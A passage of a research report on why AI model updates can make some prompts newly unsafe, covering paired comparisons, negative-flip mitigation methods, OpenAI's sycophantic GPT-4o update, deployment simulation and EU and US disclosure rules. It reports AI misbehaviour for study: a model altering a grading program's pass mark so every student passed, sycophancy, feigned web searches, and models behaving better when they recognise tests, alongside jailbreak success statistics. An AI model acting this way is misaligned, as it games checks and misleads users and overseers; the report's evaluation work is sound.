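Only one test of these releases includes specific examples of requests that the old version refused and the new one answered. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. It gave each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52. According to Futurism, the prompts that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 answered included requests for a fictional suicide note, for information about methods of self-harm and for help with hiding an eating disorder. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) reports that the CCDH blames the increase on OpenAI's switch from refusals to "safe completions".

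Each of these examples compares one answer from each model, so some of them could be due to chance. The overall rise of 11 failures would be significant on McNemar's test only if the answers to at most seven prompts had changed from harmful to safe. GPT-5 was also worse on average in this test, so the ordinary ASR would have alerted a reviewer. None of the studies reports a specific prompt that became unsafe in a release with a lower ASR.

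Mitra's data nevertheless show that such prompts exist. Mitra searched for attacks on each Gemma model, then replayed the attacks kept from each search on the other generations. Of the attacks kept from the searches against Gemma 4, 12.3% worked on Gemma 4. No replay on another generation had an average success rate above 7.9%. At least 4.4% of the attacks from the Gemma 4 searches, or about 11 per search, must therefore have worked on Gemma 4 and failed on Gemma 2, even though Gemma 4 had the lower ASR.

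This does not show how common such prompts are, because the search had kept the attacks that worked best against Gemma 4, and some of the labels are probably judge errors. Mitra has released the study's code and data, which may let others list the attacks and check the answers.

Franco's counts allow a similar inference, but only about intents, because the attacker wrote new prompts for each model and the two models may never have received the same words. Under the adaptive attack, total failures fell from 667 for Opus 4.8 to 393 for Fable 5, but Fable 5 failed on more intents in three categories, by 2, 10 and 14. It therefore failed on at least 26 intents that Opus 4.8 had handled safely. Franco did not repeat the attack on an unchanged model, so the variation between runs is unknown.

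The rates Li and colleagues published correspond to violations in 5 of 79 valid runs for GPT-5.1 and 17 of 80 for GPT-5.5. One of the 17 may have no valid counterpart from GPT-5.1, so between 11 and 17 runs became newly unsafe. The table of individual scenarios doesn't show which runs these were, because it pools the results of all 12 current models and leaves out their predecessors.

Li and colleagues compared individual runs across models of different sizes. Of 80 runs, 10 were safe with the smaller gpt-oss model but unsafe with the larger one, and 4 were the reverse. In one of the ten, the task was to evaluate student assessments, with a target pass rate of 85%. The smaller model reported the true rate of 71%. The larger one read the grading program, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried other marks until every student passed.

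For Qwen 3.6, the larger model broke the rules in 28.8% of runs, compared with 43.8% for the smaller one. It avoided 13 of the smaller model's failures but failed in one run that the smaller model had handled safely. An operator switching to the larger model would therefore get a better average despite the new failure, although this comparison is between model sizes rather than successive releases. Li and colleagues have released the run records and the judges' outputs, so others could make the same count for successive releases if the records include the predecessors.

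Persistent failures are easier to demonstrate than new ones, because a tester can take an attack that worked on the old version and try it on the new one. In *Security Stress Test*, for example, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that a jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To find prompts that only the new version fails on, a tester needs the old version's safe answers, and few testers publish those.

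Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on 78 model releases, gives rates for each benchmark but withholds the prompts to keep them out of training data. Gray Swan could still publish the number of prompts that newly produce unsafe responses after each update without revealing any of them.

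## Why training changes which prompts fail

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The loss is an average, so it can fall while the model gets worse on some examples. Researchers have designed training methods to prevent this, but most reduce the overall improvement or work only for some updates.

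### What the loss measures

Yan and colleagues write the usual loss for N examples as

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer yᵢ for the input xᵢ. Suppose there are only two examples, both harmful requests to which the right answer is a refusal. The old version refuses the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.51. The new version refuses the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.95, for a loss of 0.48. By this measure the new version is better, although it will usually comply with a request that the old version usually refused. Reinforcement learning, which raises an average reward instead of lowering an average loss, has the same weakness.

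Many different sets of weights give about the same loss. The set a training run reaches depends on the model's design, the data, the training settings and the random starting values. This is why Yan and colleagues' two image classifiers, which differed only in their starting values, were equally accurate but disagreed on a tenth of the images.

Language-model updates often continue from existing weights, but models trained this way can still fail on inputs they previously handled. Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned one pretrained classifier twice to recognize plants and animals. The two resulting classifiers had error rates of 40.7% and 41.1%, yet on 7.8% of all images, the second was wrong where the first had been right. Fine-tuning the old classifier itself on more data also produced such negative flips. A large improvement in accuracy does not remove them either. Replacing AlexNet, a classifier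 from 2012, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still introduced new errors on about 3% of images.

Putting a prompt in the training data may not protect it from new failures. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the relative rate of negative flips was higher on the training images than on new ones.

### Thinking modes and reasoning training

Successive releases usually differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which change caused a flip. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, kept the weights fixed and changed only whether Alibaba's open Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, a setting called thinking mode. They sent 1,636 harmful requests from the AILuminate and SORRY-Bench suites to four sizes of the model, with thinking mode on and off. A judge model labeled the reasoning and the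 answer separately.

| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, thinking off → on | Paired rise in unsafe answers (points) | Paired rise in unsafe reasoning or answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% → 52.8% | 6.16 | 9.96 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% → 40.8% | 9.24 | 13.39 |
| 4 billion | 16.4% → 18.9% | 3.18 | 6.48 |
| 8 billion | 18.3% → 20.0% | 1.72 | 5.20 |

The third column covers only requests answered in both modes. The last column counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was unsafe. With thinking off there is no reasoning to grade, so thinking mode has an extra way to fail in that column. Unsafe reasoning matters when people can read it, as they can with open models. For a product that shows only answers, the relevant column is the third, where the rise for the largest model narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0535). The four rises in the last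 column are far too large to be chance.

The largest model's difference and p-value correspond to 112 requests that got an unsafe answer only with thinking on and 84 that got one only with thinking off. The label therefore changed on 196 requests, although the unsafe rate rose by less than two points. Some of these changes are probably noise, because each request got only one answer per mode. Under a second judge, which comes with SORRY-Bench, the rises on that suite were larger, at 14 to 22 points, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

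These figures show that a provider can introduce unsafe responses to some prompts the model previously handled safely just by turning thinking on by default. They do not measure an effect of training, because the weights were the same in both modes.

For training itself, Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. Two branches, Instruct and Think, start from the same base model. Each goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favor the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning (RL). These are the shares of unsafe answers:

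| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The first stage made both branches much safer, and DPO then undid part of the gain. In the Instruct branch, DPO raised the unsafe rate on AILuminate by 4.1 points, so at least about 49 of the 1,200 requests newly drew unsafe responses. Two runs of the SFT checkpoint on that suite differed by only 0.6 points. Reinforcement learning then lowered the Instruct branch's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench and raised it on AILuminate, but those changes were barely larger than the differences between repeat runs.

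The finished Think model was less safe than the finished Instruct model on both suites. On SORRY-Bench, the published result corresponds to 25 requests that only Think failed and 9 that only Instruct failed. This does not prove that reasoning training caused the difference, because the two branches also used different data and objectives.

In another pair of models, which one complied more often depended on how the requests were worded. Latif and colleagues describe VibeThinker-3B as a reasoning-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B. VibeThinker complied with 38.5% of SORRY-Bench's original requests, compared with 28.2% for Qwen. When the researchers reworded the requests in 20 styles, VibeThinker's average fell to 29.0% while Qwen's rose to 38.0%. The most effective style worked on Qwen 94.3% of the time, but no style worked on VibeThinker more than 58.8% of the time. Part of VibeThinker's apparent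 resistance may come from unfinished responses, since it reached a final answer on only 82% of the original requests.

### Harmless data and safety data

Companies often fine-tune a model on examples from their own business. If all the examples are harmless, the loss does not rise when the model stops refusing harmful requests. Latif and colleagues cite experiments by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety. One possible reason they cite is that safety training mostly affects the opening words of an answer. If so, a small change in how answers begin could undo many refusals.

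*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, cites evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken some categories of refusal more than others. A company that retests only one category after fine-tuning could therefore miss the categories that weakened most. This evidence is about categories and does not identify individual prompts.

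OLMo 3 shows more directly how much the goal of training matters. Its developers also made five variants of the base model by reinforcement learning alone, each with a different goal. The variant trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 25.7% for the programming variant and 55.7% for the variant trained on general tasks. The mathematics variant gave fewer unsafe answers than the base model on SORRY-Bench (35.1% compared with 39.0%) but more on AILuminate (39.2% compared with 35.4%). The base model received its requests in a different format, which may explain some of its differences from the variants but not the differences among them.

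Safety training can have side effects too. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which safety fine-tuning made models better at resisting jailbreaks but easier to mislead on classification tasks. Both properties concern hostile inputs, so a developer might expect them to improve together.

### Copying the old version where it was right

Giving more weight in the loss to the examples that the old version got right does not reliably reduce negative flips. When Yan and colleagues doubled the weight of these examples, negative flips fell only from 6.4% to 5.7% on one set of images, and rose from 7.8% to 11.1% on the plant and animal images.

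A classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. The better method, focal distillation, trains the new model to match the old model's scores instead of only its correct labels.

1. Run the old model on every training image. Save its scores and note whether it chose the right label.
2. Calculate the new model's ordinary loss.
3. For each image, add a penalty for the distance between the two models' scores: [α + β × (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)] × ½‖new scores − old scores‖².
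4. Adjust the new model's weights to reduce the total.

Yan and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 5, so the penalty counts six times as much on images the old model got right. For two classifiers of the same design, this cut negative flips from 6.4% to about 2.4%, as described earlier, and raised the error rate by 0.2 points.

Imitating the old model only where it was right (α = 0, β = 1) left 5.3% of images newly wrong, compared with 3.9% when the new model imitated it equally on all images (α = 1, β = 0). Yan and colleagues attribute this to the new model needing to learn the old one's behavior from all the examples. In a safety update, the new model would then also imitate the old version on prompts it failed, which could preserve some of those failures.

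Focal distillation loses more corrections when the new model is supposed to be much better than the old one. In an update to a larger classifier, it reduced newly wrong images from 4.9% to 2.9%, but the error rates imply that newly correct images also fell, from about 9.3% to 6.6%. When the update also added training data, newly wrong images fell from 3.6% to 2.4% and newly correct ones from about 15% to 10%, so the method lost about four corrections for every new error it prevented.

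When the old and new systems each averaged the scores of 16 classifiers, only 1.7% of images went from correctly to incorrectly classified, and accuracy improved. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that running 16 models for every request is too expensive for most services.

### Protecting resistance to attack

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied attacks on image classifiers. An attacker may change each color value of a photo by up to about 3% of its range, which a person would hardly notice, to make the classifier choose the wrong label. The researchers call a photo a robustness negative flip if they found no successful attack on it against the old model but found one against the new model. They searched for attacks on each model separately, so the measure is closer to Franco's count of failed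 intents than to a count of failures on fixed prompts.

When a model was updated to a more robust one, between 2% and 6% of photos became newly vulnerable to attack. One update lowered the overall rate of successful attacks from 41.6% to 40.7% but made 6.3% of photos newly vulnerable.

Focal distillation made this much worse. Across ten updates, it lowered the average error rate on unaltered photos by 4.6 points but raised the error rate under attack by 15.1 points. In the worst update, the share of newly vulnerable photos rose from 5.3% to 40.4%. The training used only unaltered photos, so nothing in the loss preserved resistance to altered ones. In this controlled example, training prevented new failures on one kind of input and caused them on another.

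The researchers' own method starts from the new, more robust model and trains it further.

1. For each training photo, search for the small alteration that makes the loss in step 2 as large as possible.
2. Calculate the loss on the altered photo as γ × (ordinary loss) + α × (distance from the new model's original scores) + β × (distance from the old model's scores, counted only if the old model labels the altered photo correctly). The three weights add up to 1.
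3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce this loss, then repeat with the next photos.

The second term keeps the new model's improvements, and the third keeps the old model's resistance to attack where it had any. On average, this lowered the error rate on unaltered photos by 1.6 percentage points and raised it under attack by 0.3 points.

Angioni and colleagues conclude that their method offers a better trade-off than its competitors because it gave the lowest total of ordinary and robustness negative flips in eight of the ten updates. Focal distillation reduced ordinary negative flips more, by an average of 1.6 points compared with 1.0 for their method. Their method avoids the damage that focal distillation did to resistance against attack, but it leaves almost as many newly vulnerable photos as installing the new model without it. The average share of these photos fell from 4.9% to 4.7%,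 a difference of about four photos in a test set of 2,000, and it rose in three of the ten updates.

### A compatibility adapter for language models

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to language models. Companies often adapt a general model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, without changing the original weights. When the developer replaces the general model, the company has to train a new adapter, and some answers that used to be right become wrong. MUSCLE adds another round of training to reduce these errors.

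1. Start with a copy of the new adapter, and keep the old and new task models as references.
2. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a training answer, check whether the copy's most probable prediction is the right one.
3. If it is right, pull the copy's probabilities toward those of the new model. If it is wrong, pull them toward those of the old model.

In symbols, with mᵢ = 1 where the copy is wrong and 0 where it is right, the loss over n tokens is

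loss = (1/n) × Σ [mᵢ × KL(old, copy) + (1 − mᵢ) × KL(new, copy)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

The best result came from an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding. Negative flips fell from 10.3% to 6.1% of questions, a reduction of about 40%, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%. Part of the reduction comes from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors also makes fewer new ones. Negative flips fell from 52% to 41% of the number expected if the two versions failed independently, a reduction of about a fifth. The extra training may itself account for some of the higher accuracy.

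MUSCLE helped most when the old and new models were about equally accurate. Updating Microsoft's Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy on HellaSwag by eight points, but adding MUSCLE slightly increased negative flips, from 3.1% to 3.3%. On school mathematics, updating Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 raised the score from 3.4% to 30.0%, but adding MUSCLE reduced the new score to 27.0% and prevented almost no negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues question whether a developer should want a new model to stay close to such a weak predecessor.

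The method also requires both versions to divide text into the same tokens, which rules out an update from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

### Applying these methods to safety

The experiments by Yan, Angioni, Echterhoff and their colleagues covered image labels, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and summaries, but did not measure refusals of harmful requests. MUSCLE could in principle train on example refusals, but its word-by-word check would count a safe refusal as wrong if its wording differed from the example. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that MUSCLE could carry over biases from the old model, though they did not test this. Unsafe answers might carry over in the same way.

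Latif and colleagues did test a related idea on harmful requests. Instead of imitating an old model's answers, they limited how far training could move its weights. After each step of training, the weights become

new weights = current weights + α × (direction that raises the reward) − α × λ × (current weights − starting weights)

The last term pulls the model back toward its starting point. With the researchers' settings, each step removes 0.5% of the distance the model has moved so far. They trained VibeThinker-3B this way on 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests, rewarding it for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the harmless ones. They then tested it on 200 other harmful requests and collected eight responses to each.

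The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. Without the pull toward the starting weights, the same training reduced it only to 13.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The model's mathematics score fell from 93.0% to 92.5% with the pull and to 91.5% without it. Safety training on a few requests can therefore improve answers to many others, with little loss in the one skill tested.

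The evidence comes from one training run of each kind. The judge that graded the test also supplied the training rewards, so the model may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. The published rates are averages, so they do not show how many of the 200 requests became less safe. Latif and colleagues released the label for every response, so anyone can compare the requests one by one.

### Closed models

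Outsiders can find regressions in closed models but can rarely test what caused them. Santos de Moura and colleagues gave 119 programming tasks to 32 models from seven developers. They collected 100 programs per task from each model and ran each one against an attack. In all seven families, the newest flagship wrote working and secure code more often than the earliest one tested.

Some weaknesses nevertheless returned or appeared for the first time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing programs that execute a user's input as code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them again. This is a reintroduced failure at the category level. GPT-4o never produced code that read outside its allotted memory, whereas OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. Several of these categories include only one or two tasks, so the results may not apply to other programs with the same kind of weakness.

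The researchers found the immediate cause of one weakness by reading the code. When a task involved searching a text, earlier models wrote a plain search, but the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the user's search term as a regular expression, a pattern with its own special symbols. An attacker can write a pattern that takes so long to process that the program stops responding.

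This explains why the programs fail but not why the newer models write them. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that training may favor more general code, but they leave the question open. The uneven effects of fine-tuning could also explain the regressions they found. The idea that Gemma 3 became less safe because it also learned to process images is a similar guess.

To test such a guess, a developer would have to train two versions that differ only in the suspected cause and run the same prompts on both. Outsiders can at least compare OLMo's published checkpoints to trace a rise in unsafe answers to one stage of training. Google and OpenAI do not release the weights of Gemini and GPT-5.6, so only their own staff could make that comparison for those models.

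## What developers report about updates and what the rules require

Outsiders can't retrain a closed model to find out why an update made some answers worse, so they depend largely on what its developer discloses. Developers publish some of this information voluntarily in blog posts and system cards, and recent rules in Europe and the United States cover part of it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

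On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such behavior can raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI's first post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

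Before release, OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, especially on behavior. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. Only the staff experts who tried the model by hand had doubts. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

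The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change rewarded the model in training for the kind of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, comparing versions that differ in only one change could have missed the cause.

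OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

No release test measured sycophancy, the behavior that changed in OpenAI's update. That is a simpler failure than a safety average improving while particular prompts get worse. The case doesn't show the latter, because no attack was involved and OpenAI published neither an attack success rate nor paired answers from the two versions. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would have helped only if the suite had contained suitable conversations and the judge had graded them for sycophancy. The A/B test is closer to the problem with averages, because the share of answers with a thumbs-up can rise even if the people who most need to hear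 disagreement get worse answers. OpenAI gave no figures showing whether this happened.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but said it would explain the known limitations of future incremental updates too. An operator could use these explanations to decide what to retest.

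### Hard prompts and ordinary use

Developers trace some declines to a category of prompts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 and prompts about illegal substances. OpenAI's system cards include results on Challenging Prompts, real requests that had previously led a model to misbehave. Readers can compare two models' results to see whether a given kind of unsafe answer, such as sexual content, became more or less common on these prompts.

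In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how well such comparisons predict behavior in ordinary use. They looked at kinds of disallowed content whose rate in real ChatGPT use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

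One likely reason is that the prompts are a selection of past failures, while the rate in ordinary use depends mostly on common requests. The hard prompts are still useful for assessing the risk from a determined attacker, but estimating how many unsafe answers the public will receive requires the rate in ordinary use.

### Simulating a release

Williams and colleagues propose a different test, which they call deployment simulation. It replays real conversations with the new model.

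1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehavior, then grade the replies. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model.
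5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and all API traffic, so an operator building on the API can't assume the forecasts apply to its product.

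For the same kinds of disallowed content, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior in the study, including deceiving users about the model's use of tools, the simulation was right for 84% of the changes of that size.

GPT-5.4 was the hardest test because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts of each rate. One extrapolated from Challenging Prompts, which cover only nine of the 20 categories, and the other assumed the previous model's rate would not change. The table shows the number of categories in which the simulation came closer to the real rate.

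| Change in the real rate | Closer than Challenging Prompts | Closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5-fold | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| At least 1.5-fold | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |

Across all categories, the simulation was not significantly better than assuming no change (p = 0.66), partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as its predecessor in many of them. But a forecast of no change can never predict a regression, and the simulation did best where the rates of misbehavior changed most.

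The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own conversations and compared them with its original replies. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation's software and the live service, not from using an older model's conversations. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team says it has since fixed the suspected cause.

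A more basic limit is that simulations can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate to account for this, but they leave it to future versions. This approach would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability if nobody had yet sent a request that uses it. The researchers recommend keeping the older stress tests for such cases.

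The simulation also makes it harder for models to tell that they are being tested, which they often can with fixed test suites. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts of the model's work and classified at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to 5.4%. If a new version recognizes tests more often than the old one did, and behaves better when it recognizes them, its score can improve without any change in real use. The tests in this comparison covered coding, mathematics and deceptive behavior, so the figures may differ for a suite of harmful requests.

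Rates in real use also change between releases. For a typical category, they varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to system prompts and other adjustments may explain some of this variation, and a developer that tests only before major releases would miss their effects.

Williams and colleagues publish only total rates, but their method could produce a prompt-by-prompt comparison. The old model has already answered every message in the sample, so a developer could grade the old and new replies and count the messages for which only the new reply is unsafe. But the old model would have to answer again inside the simulation, because otherwise the software would cause some of the differences. OpenAI has already done such reruns to trace its forecasting errors.

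Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public ones could help forecast a model's behavior. They used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which researchers collected from consenting users in 2023 and 2024. With these, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. An outside group could therefore roughly forecast how a new model will behave in chat, but not in work with many software tools.

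### Which claims outsiders can check

System cards also describe a model's behavior in words. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, 2026) examined the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found 56 claims about self-harm, violence or bias. They judged that an outsider could test 29 of them by prompting the model (20 of the 31 claims about Claude and 9 of the 25 about GPT-5.5). Eighteen of the other 27 concerned behavior that users can't observe or tests that outsiders can't repeat, and six concerned a single component, such as a filter, rather than the whole system. No prompt could show whether the remaining three were true. The search for claims was incomplete because the software that selected passages missed five of the 15 relevant sections.

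The researchers looked for SORRY-Bench prompts relevant to each of the 29 testable claims and found some for 17. For nine of these, a model that answered a harmful request would contradict the claim. Claude refused 94 of the 97 prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then sent both models 1,836 reworded versions, made by substituting synonyms, paraphrasing the request or changing the group of people it mentioned. Three automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with a reworded version.

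People who read all 312 cases confirmed only 19 of them (6.1%). In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so answering was not a failure. That would not happen when a tester sends the same prompts to two versions of a model, but judging errors would still occur. In the 135 cases where the harmful intent had survived or was unclear, people decided that 94 of the answers (70%) did not really comply. Kadadekar's reviewer rejected a similar share of apparent label changes (73%). A developer that published an unchecked list of newly unsafe prompts might therefore greatly overstate the number of new failures.

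The 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine claims, but that result depends on how broadly one reads the claims. In one case, Claude refused to list slurs against one racial group and then listed slurs against another, and it did so again in four more tries. Moshood and colleagues count this against the system card's statement that Claude does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Anthropic wrote that statement about the results of a particular bias test, which uses a different kind of question. Claude's answer is plainly a failure, but it is less clear that it makes the statement false. The three researchers who decided which claims a failure would contradict agreed only moderately.

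Claims about updates are even harder to contradict. A developer's claim that its new model refuses harmful requests more often than the last one can be true even if the new model complies with a harmful request that the old one refused. To check the claim, an outsider would need access to both versions and a test suite similar to the developer's.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can meet these duties by following a code of practice or in another way. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online copy of the relevant part of the code. The drafters assumed this part would apply to between 5 and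 15 companies.

The chapter covers "systemic" risks, and four always count as systemic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Developers also have to consider other risks, such as those to public health, but the code might not cover a new failure on an ordinary phishing request.

Developers who sign the code give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before or when they release a model, with a short delay possible in some cases. They must update the report if they have reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's behavior. When a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, they must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they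 must also give the office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each updated report includes a log of what changed and why.

The report must contain the results of all relevant tests and describe how the scores compare "across the model versions". This seems to require developers to compare a model with its predecessor. But a developer could argue that comparing versions that exist side by side is enough, because the code's glossary gives examples of such versions, including ones with different tools or safeguards. Under either reading, developers must compare scores, not results on individual prompts.

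Developers must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five examples would rarely reveal a regression. If 25 of 1,000 prompts newly produce unsafe answers, a random sample of five has about a 12% chance of including at least one of them. The reader would also need the old version's answer to know that the failure was new. The AI Office could ask for a larger sample and compare it with one from an earlier report, but the two might have few prompts in common.

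The code treats a model more lightly if its developer can show that it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which may be an earlier release. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have passed a full assessment. For each risk, the developer has to satisfy three conditions:

1. It does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
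2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. It knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that the risk is higher.

A developer that meets these conditions doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk and can skip or shorten parts of the full assessment. If the model qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly reports are unnecessary too. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report, which the code otherwise expects when it would help assess or reduce the risks.

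The scores in the second condition measure only what a model can do. An update that left a model's knowledge of biology unchanged would therefore pass, even if the model began answering some dangerous questions that it used to refuse. The third condition should catch the problem, but only if the developer knows about it, and the condition does not require testing the old prompts on the new model. The code calls for a safety margin to cover measurement errors and missing information, but a developer that compared only average refusal rates could still sincerely report that it knew of no relevant difference.

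### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This requirement is already in force, according to the National Law Review. The report gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information.

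Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not list a comparison with the previous version, even of averages, among the required contents. It also defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Most harmful requests in an ordinary safety suite fall far below that threshold.

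Large developers also decide what counts as a substantial modification, and must publish a framework that describes how they decide. A change like the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had considered too subtle to announce, might not qualify under a developer's own criteria. If it did, the developer would have to publish a report, but the required risk summaries would not need to mention sycophancy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments added a transparency report that mirrors California's, according to the law firm Cooley (*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). As in California, the requirement also applies to substantially modified models, and the developer's framework has to explain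 when a modification is large enough to count (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). If the reports match as closely as Cooley describes, New York won't require a comparison with the previous version either.

The two states differ more on incident reporting. Developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In California, a critical safety incident generally involves actual death, injury or catastrophic damage, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer that learns from testing or a customer that its model now responds unsafely to a prompt would not usually have to report it.

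## Review methods that compare versions prompt by prompt

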